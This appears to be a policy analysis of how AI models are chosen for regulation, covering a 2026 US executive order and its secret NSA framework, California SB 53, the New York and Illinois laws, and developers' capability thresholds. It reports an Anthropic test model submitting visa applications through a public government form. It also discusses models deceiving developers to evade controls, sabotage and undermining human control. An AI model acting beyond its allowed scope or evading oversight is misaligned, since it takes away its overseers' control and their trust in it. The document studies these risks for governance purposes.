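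On 4 August officials briefed companies on the framework at staff level. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day. It expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to release the framework publicly. Only companies in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), leaving other firms, researchers and allied governments to guess. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

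The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. If so, the exemption makes sense procedurally, because thirty days of private access followed by a release to trusted partners would serve little purpose for a model that everyone will soon be able to download. But an attacker can run an open-weight model on a private machine and remove its safeguards without leaving the developer any record, so a rule based on danger would have at least as much reason to cover it as a closed model. Biden's definition included models that could easily be modified to become dangerous, and it applied regardless of safeguards, so it would have treated open-weight models as strictly as any others.

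### New demands from the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the signing as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence", or SI. Heads of AI companies signed a nonbinding accord with the president that same month. In October a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

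The task force made its first demand after one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not break into any agency's systems. The task force said that all AI companies must report and remedy such incidents, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, noted, based on Axios' account, that the statement specified no penalties and no means of enforcement. Unlike a capability threshold, this trigger depends on an incident having happened. Nobody needs to measure what the model could do, but the warning comes only after the model has misbehaved.

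The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These are close to the three examples in section 3(k). Within two years of revoking Biden's definition, the White House was studying much the same dangers, although no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

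On 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord", as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it, quoting Semafor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The companies' new internal controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas", but the full definition of those areas is still open, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has decided which dangers they should check for.

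### The case for acting on a named hazard

The best argument for Executive Order 14409 is that its measures fit the danger it addresses. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If the NSA sees it early, followed by hospitals, banks and water companies, they can repair some of their systems before the public release. The order asks agencies to help with this, mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates for early access, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. A finding that a model equals the best in general ability would not have shown that these steps were needed. The Congressional Research Service agrees that early review could help the government catch vulnerabilities and potential abuse sooner, and it compares covered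 frontier models with sensors, lasers and other technologies that have both civilian and military uses.

Speed is another advantage. The administration signed an order less than two months after Anthropic's preview and finished the framework two months later. The EU had still not updated its compute threshold by July 2026. The NSA controls the American threshold, so the agency can presumably raise it as models and defences improve, without a new order or a vote.

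The order also leaves most developers alone. A company whose model is excellent at law or medicine but mediocre at hacking has no reason to spend 30 days with the NSA. The government also knows more than companies do about which systems its adversaries are attacking and which of its own are weak. A benchmark that draws on this knowledge could track the risk better than any public test, although outsiders couldn't verify that it does.

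One weakness of an executive order is that a president can revoke it by signing another. Biden's definition ended this way, and Trump's could too, which is one reason members of Congress have proposed putting such powers into statute.

### Secrecy

Most critics of the order object that nobody outside the process can read the rule. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the public will not learn which companies are covered, what criteria the evaluators use, who the trusted partners are or which companies were invited. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports the worry that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. Semafor pointed out that a company that was not briefed would have to decide whether to join the scheme without knowing its terms.

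The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. A classified benchmark gives outsiders little they could verify. Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, points out that without the framework's text, nobody can tell whether it prevents a company from sharing its model with other governments. Such a restriction could affect the safety work of allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release.

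The administration has answered mainly by pointing to the finished framework and the briefings for industry. The order provides for the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It is also reasonable to argue that the benchmark should stay classified, because a developer could train a model to do badly on published tests, and realistic test tasks might show attackers where American systems are weak.

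That argument supports keeping the test questions secret, but not withholding a plain description of the threshold. Section 3(k) publicly described the cyber hazard in one sentence that gave attackers no help. The NSA could say, for example, that a model qualifies once it can break into a well-defended network without help, while keeping the practice network secret. Developers would then know roughly whether their models were covered, and Congress could debate whether the threshold was right. The present arrangement is less clear than either Biden's interim rule or the EU's 10^25 threshold, because developers can find out whether a model is covered only by asking.

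### One agency as author and judge

A separate problem is that if the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, nobody independent checks either decision. The agency also has its own interest in these models, because its work includes breaking into foreign computer systems and a model that is good at this is valuable to it. A developer that disagrees with the NSA has no obvious way to appeal. Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

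As a safeguard, the order requires the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA before deciding. This brings in other points of view, but all of them come from within the executive branch, under the same president. CAISI used to provide a partial check by publishing its reviews, so the decision to pause them looks worse alongside the NSA's new role than it would alone. An ordinary remedy would be to have one body set the threshold and another apply it, with a classified appeal for developers.

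### How voluntary the scheme is

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports the vice president's stated preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and section 3(c) gives that preference legal form. Critics doubt that companies have much choice. The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview together create a gate that companies cannot publicly assess or challenge. Conner's title refers to a "de facto" licensing system. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an AI policy newsletter, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) even describe a bill requiring government approval before release as formalising what the administration already does.

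Companies are clearly under pressure to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client memo from the law firm Skadden, that the order provides no penalties for staying out, but they warn that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners. They give no example of a company that has been disadvantaged this way. The June letter is stronger evidence of pressure, because it showed every developer that the government could stop a model by another route. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor will probably hesitate to decline an invitation to talk.

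The pressure to take part works mainly on large American companies that sell to the government and expect to deal with it for years. A developer with no federal contracts and no wish to become a trusted partner loses little by staying out, and a foreign developer loses even less. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. Open-weight models are also exempt. A model as good at hacking as Mythos could therefore reach the public before anyone in the government has seen it.

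## State laws that select by compute and define harm by named catastrophes

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, regulates the most powerful AI models. Training compute determines which developers must comply. The law also names dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, but these affect only what a covered developer must assess and report. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same scheme.

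### Who has to comply

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a *foundation model* as one that is trained on a broad data set, has a general design and can be adapted to many different tasks. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training took more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and other material modifications by the developer. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun training one and intends to exceed that figure.

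The second test is revenue. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue, from any kind of business, in the previous calendar year. Most of the Act's requirements apply only to companies that meet both tests, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted soon after the signing. At the time, analysts thought only a few models were above the compute threshold.

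A smaller frontier developer must publish a short factual report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must, in addition, write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. The framework describes, among other things, the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about models that could. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Normally every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of models.

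The thresholds in the framework are the closest thing in the Act to a hazard-specific duty trigger. The company sets them itself. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The Act has no intervention trigger, so no official can use it to hold back a model because it has become too dangerous.

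Named dangers also trigger the duty to report a *critical safety incident*. A developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth can be reported before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The visa applications that Anthropic's test model submitted in 2026 would probably not have qualified, unless the model had also deceived Anthropic's own monitoring.

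### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The Act defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by how it comes about. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on or use of a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm. The harm must be "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or property losses above $1 billion. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

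- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A medical model that gave 200 patients the wrong dose would do enough harm to meet the first condition, but dosing errors are not on the list.

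The entry on cyberattacks excludes attacks in which people supervise the model. If a criminal gang used a model to find flaws in a power company's software and directed each step of the attack, the attack would fall outside the definition even if it did $2 billion of damage. Trump's order of June 2026 arose from worries about models' ability to help with such attacks, regardless of who gives the instructions.

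The Act also excludes risks from information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that a model causes in combination with other software without contributing materially to it. A separate clause excludes any loss in the value of shares. If a model ran thousands of fake investors and caused the stock market to lose billions of dollars in value, that loss would not count toward the total, although money the model stole from victims might.

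The exclusion for public information follows from the idea of *marginal risk*, the extra danger that a model adds to what earlier technology already allowed. A September 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making a pathogen. But the exclusion depends on whether the information is public, while the danger in the committee's example comes from combining it and guiding the user. The Act does not settle whether a tailored set of instructions is "substantially similar" to information scattered across a dozen papers, and the exclusion will cover more as more material becomes public.

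### An invented model under the Act

Larkfield, a hypothetical company, is training a chatbot with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the main training run takes 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Larkfield also plans to spend 3.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.07 × 10^26, above the threshold. Because the Act also counts compute that a developer intends to use, Larkfield is a frontier developer from the day training starts.

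Larkfield had $300 million in revenue last year, but it counts as large and needs a framework because it belongs to a software group that took in $2 billion. Larkfield decides that a model will cross its biological threshold if biology graduates can use the model to plan laboratory work that would otherwise need a specialist. Once a model crosses that threshold, the framework requires a filter on virology questions and tighter security for the model's parameters.

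The finished model crosses the threshold. Larkfield must add the filter and the security because its framework requires them, and it must publish a summary of what it found. If it leaves out the filter, the Attorney General can sue. If Larkfield had set a much higher threshold, the same model would have needed no filter, and the Act sets no standard for judging that threshold wrong.

Larkfield also has to judge whether the model's help is a catastrophic risk under the law. The exclusion for public information probably applies if the model only restates a textbook, but probably doesn't if it can explain from a photograph why a cell culture failed. Larkfield then has to estimate whether such help could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. A laboratory test can show what the model can do, but this estimate also depends on who might use the model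 and what else they would need.

A year later, Larkfield distils the chatbot into a small model that keeps most of its skill in virology, using 5 × 10^24 operations. The small model is probably not a frontier model, since Larkfield trained it afresh instead of modifying the old one. The framework need not cover it, Larkfield can release it without a report, and reporting its incidents is voluntary. The Act's whistleblower rules still apply, because they define catastrophic risk by reference to *foundation* models, with no minimum compute. A Larkfield employee responsible for managing such risks could therefore warn the Attorney General about the small model and be protected against retaliation. An employee with the same worry at a company that had never trained a frontier model would not have this protection.

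### From the vetoed bill to the signed one

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried a year earlier with SB 1047. That bill also selected models by compute, covering those that took 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Its duties were much heavier than those in SB 53. Developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down before training began, followed by outside audits. The bill would also have used named harms as a trigger for intervention, by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

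Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, he warned that covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote, "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The hypothetical model trained only on viral genomes illustrates this problem, which is a good argument against relying on compute alone.

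Newsom's message only partly supports hazard-specific triggers. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in high-risk environments, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These criteria concern how people use a system, and a law built on them would look more like the EU's rules for AI products than like Biden's section 3(k).

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. The committee quotes the report's advice that no single threshold metric suits every purpose, and that lawmakers need a way to change the metrics as well as the threshold values. By then, bills in several states had shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047, as the Carnegie Endowment described in July 2025.

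The July 2025 version of SB 53 separately defined *dangerous capability*, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for that month's hearing. The term meant a foundation model's capacity to give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", commit certain crimes with limited human intervention, or evade control. That version defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, involving one of these capabilities.

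In September the legislature merged the first definition into the second. The casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50, which made the definition wider, but most of the other changes made it narrower. The definition no longer covers helping a human hacker, and the requirement of "limited human intervention" became a requirement of no meaningful oversight. The July draft had covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final text covers only a single incident, so a model that stole $2 billion in a million small frauds might not be covered. The merger also removed the only passage that defined a dangerous ability independently of the damage it might do. A later law could have used that passage as a trigger.

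The legislature also narrowed the bill's coverage of small models. Under the July draft, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 had duties for all its foundation models, and had to explain how it excluded any that posed no material catastrophic risk. Larkfield's small model would have been covered unless Larkfield could explain why it was safe. The draft also required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if developers behind the frontier might create substantial catastrophic risk. The September amendments limited the duties to models above the threshold and left only a finding in the Act's preamble that models from developers behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill partly because it left out small, dangerous models, but the Act he signed a year later also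 leaves them out.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027, according to an opinion article on Fox News. The original version differed significantly from California's law. Its threshold for "critical harm" was 100 deaths or serious injuries, as the trade association CCIA noted. It also set a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the minimum cost for distilled models at $5 million.

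Amendments in March 2026 replaced the general cost minimum and the clause on distilled models with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Removing the cost minimum simplified the law, but removing the distillation clause was a loss, because distillation is among the easiest ways to put a frontier model's abilities into a model that no compute threshold will cover.

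Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exclusions, but shortens California's deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours.

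| Law or draft | Models or developers covered | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Mass casualties or $500 million |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Developers that had trained any model above 10^26 | More than 100 people or $1 billion |
| SB 53 as signed | Models above 10^26, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
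| RAISE Act, New York, original | Models above 10^26 and $100 million in training cost, and some distilled models | 100 people or $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended, and Illinois SB 315 | Nearly identical to SB 53 as signed | Nearly identical to SB 53 as signed |

The main new provision in Illinois is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, which no other American law requires. California's legislature had planned audits from 2030 but dropped them in the September amendments. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the auditor can have no financial interest in the company, sees unredacted documents and reports any material departure from the rules. The audit covers compliance, so an auditor at Larkfield would check whether the company added the virology filter when its model crossed the threshold, but would have no duty to decide whether the threshold was sensible.

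The three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a national standard, under the name "reverse federalism". Companies benefit from having one definition to learn, but all three states now have the same gaps, including cyberattacks under human direction and dangerous models below the 10^26 compute threshold.

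### Why separate the two tests

The best reason for the split is that a company knows its compute and revenue before training but learns its model's abilities only later. California's law uses each kind of information when it becomes available, and a company must look for dangers whether or not it has already found any.

The legislature evidently wanted to keep basing coverage on compute. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers. It must consider whether companies could tell before training that the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result. The Assembly committee says the department may propose criteria based on capabilities, but a coverage test based on specific hazards would do badly on at least the first of these.

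Covering a harmless model by mistake also adds little work. If such a model crosses the threshold of 10^26 operations, a small company has to publish a page or two of facts, and a large one has to do assessments that the biggest developers mostly did already.

Supporters of SB 53 think its main value lies in the documentation it requires. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and gives the government some ways to check them. In the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier*, Bailey (2026) similarly considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

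It is unclear how much evidence the law will produce. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027. Reporting on small models is optional, so legislators will learn little from the system about whether those models need their own law.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 compute threshold, which the Biden administration chose before any model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The think tank wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and update it regularly. Dangerous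 capabilities would then be part of the test for coverage.

The growing number of models is the less serious part of this complaint, because the revenue test limits the heavy duties to far fewer companies. The objection that training keeps getting more efficient is harder to answer, since some leading models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The revenue test doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to companies that already meet the compute threshold.

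### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a developer's spending instead of on its models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have duties for all its risky activities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is getting harder to define. It is unclear whether the total should include failed runs that a company restarts, or compute used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 resolves some of the uncertainty by counting reinforcement learning, but its definition does not mention synthetic data, which the EU includes. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with similar triggers could count compute differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not another. New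 York and Illinois have copied California's wording but are not obliged to follow its interpretation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think model-based rules overlook dangers that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build a powerful model of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep a laboratory safe. A company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has the knowledge but not the skill. The risk then appears only when someone connects them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of internal process can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Regulating products one by one makes more sense for drugs, which don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

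This approach would handle Larkfield's small model well. A covered company might have to regularly disclose major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in *any* of its models, regardless of how much compute the model took or whether it legally counted as new.

SB 53 combines regulation of models with regulation of companies. It starts with a model, adds a test of the company's revenue, and imposes some duties on the company as a whole, such as internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a hybrid a possible intermediate step. But revenue is a worse measure than spending. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models, and California would require only the short report, incident reports and honest statements. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would avoid this by covering any company that spent $100 million in a year and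 $5 million on a single model, with no compute threshold.

A company might try to avoid a spending test by dividing its costs among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law have long had ways to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few developers at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier, and suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

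They oppose making coverage depend on dangerous properties in general, but accept in a footnote that it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model *clearly* exhibits certain highly dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers draft the trigger cautiously. Used alongside a compute or spending test, such a trigger could cover the small, specialised models mentioned in Newsom's veto message, which the laws of California, New York and Illinois all leave out.

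## Developers' own capability thresholds

The state laws require the largest developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but let the companies decide what those thresholds are. Several companies had already been setting such thresholds voluntarily for years. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed later that year, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its own in May 2024.

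A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. It works as a duty trigger that the company sets for itself, and also as a private version of an intervention trigger, because the company may have to hold the model back if the safeguards aren't ready.

### From a named danger to a safeguard

A company starts with a danger, such as biological weapons, and works out how a model could contribute to it. It considers who the attackers might be, what stops them today and which of those obstacles a model could remove. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in one of these ways.

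The company then tests its models. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" as an early warning, which serve much the same purpose as the safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice. When a model reaches one, the company examines the model more closely and draws up a response plan. Its testers try to give the model the software tools and extra computing power that real users would probably add.

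The response usually combines security measures, which make the model's parameters harder to steal, with deployment measures, which limit what users can do. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and closing suspicious accounts. Before Google DeepMind releases a model at a critical level, it also prepares a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

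Google DeepMind and Microsoft tie their safeguards to named hazards, but both use rough measures of general ability to help decide which models need closer testing. Google DeepMind decides whether a new version of a model needs another full assessment based partly on its size and its scores on general benchmarks. Microsoft's 2025 framework treats general skills such as reasoning and software engineering as early signs that a model may need tests for particular dangers.

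Companies differ in how much of this they write down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found twelve with provisions on accountability. Only eight gave conditions for halting development plans, and seven dealt with *elicitation*, the effort to bring out a model's full ability during a test. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft covered all three topics, while xAI's covered only accountability.

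### The thresholds in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework dates from April 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying the framework's top level in August 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
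|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models that "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use potentially catastrophic weapons; models that "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel ones | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | "Provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with additional harm "at severe scale" |
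| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | "Provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", with additional harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher" a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Models have left AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates"; or a model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI |
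| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify |
| What follows | Filters, access controls and security for weapons; heavier monitoring, alignment tests and security research for AI research | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: adequate safeguards during development too | A safety case before release, and a recommended level of security |

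OpenAI defines its two capability levels in the same general terms for every danger. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one at the Critical level could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". The safeguards differ by danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that High capability in biology requires security controls and protections against misuse, while High capability in AI research requires only security controls. It adds that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level.

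Anthropic's second weapons threshold is much more specific than the first. It concerns a well-funded team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets that team develop and use a novel weapon for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

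All three companies measure uplift against a fixed point in the past. Anthropic compares novel-weapons uplift with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, OpenAI compares biology uplift with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. If a company instead compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a large danger without any model crossing the threshold.

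The AI-research thresholds exist because a company that automates its own research could develop all the other dangerous capabilities very quickly. Anthropic's version involves doubling the rate of progress. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the yearly "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81.

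The doubling must be relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a constant pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Suppose the yearly scaleup would have dropped from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold scaleup equals two threefold ones in a row, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress might continue at the same pace.

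Two of the policies also cover models that might work against their developers. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Google DeepMind has a lower "tracked" level for a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Both cover largely the same risk as the third example in Biden's executive order.

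Other developers set thresholds differently. Under Meta's 2025 framework, which is based on catastrophic outcomes, Meta would stop developing a model that would *uniquely* enable one of those outcomes, unless it could reduce the risk. This threshold is high, since a model that helps only as much as its competitors do would not meet it. xAI sets numerical limits, such as the 1-in-20 rate on restricted questions. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in 2025 with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks.

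### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the safety levels for biological laboratories. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make CBRN weapons needed ASL-3 safeguards.

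Since October 2024, the policy had also required people who wanted to release a model under the existing safeguards to make a positive case that it was far enough below each threshold.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The company could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, as it had done for earlier models, but it had not concluded that the model did cross it. In one of its trials, participants tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without the usual safeguards. The plans written with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those written with only the internet.

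This was real evidence of uplift, but it left considerable doubt. The groups were small, and a good written plan doesn't show that someone could build a working weapon, because laboratory work takes hands-on skill that a chatbot may not be able to teach. Anthropic did not wait for better evidence, because its own rule required the safeguards even when a result was uncertain.

The safeguards were fairly narrow. In 2024 Anthropic had described plans for four layers of protection:

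- access controls suited to different groups of users;
- automatic filters that check requests and answers as they appear;
- slower monitoring that looks for threats afterwards;
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's protections.

The planned security measures included a requirement that several people authorise access to the model's parameters. Most customers had no reason to ask about weapons and would rarely have noticed the filters. The burden of a false alarm was therefore modest, which is a good reason to trigger this kind of duty when a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability.

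Eight days before activating the ASL-3 standards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in version 2.2 of its policy so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users who might find a universal jailbreak, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. This reasoning is plausible, but the company changed the standard just before having to meet it and didn't need any outside body's approval.

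### Holding back models that are good at hacking

In April 2026, two months before Trump's order on cyber capability, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software rather than to the general public. The aim of this program, called Project Glasswing, was to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, since it had no cyber threshold in April. Version 3.4 still has none. Anthropic judged a named danger to be serious and chose a release plan to suit it. Like the early access in Trump's order, this supports using named hazards to guide action. It is weaker evidence for written thresholds, since Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any in its policy.

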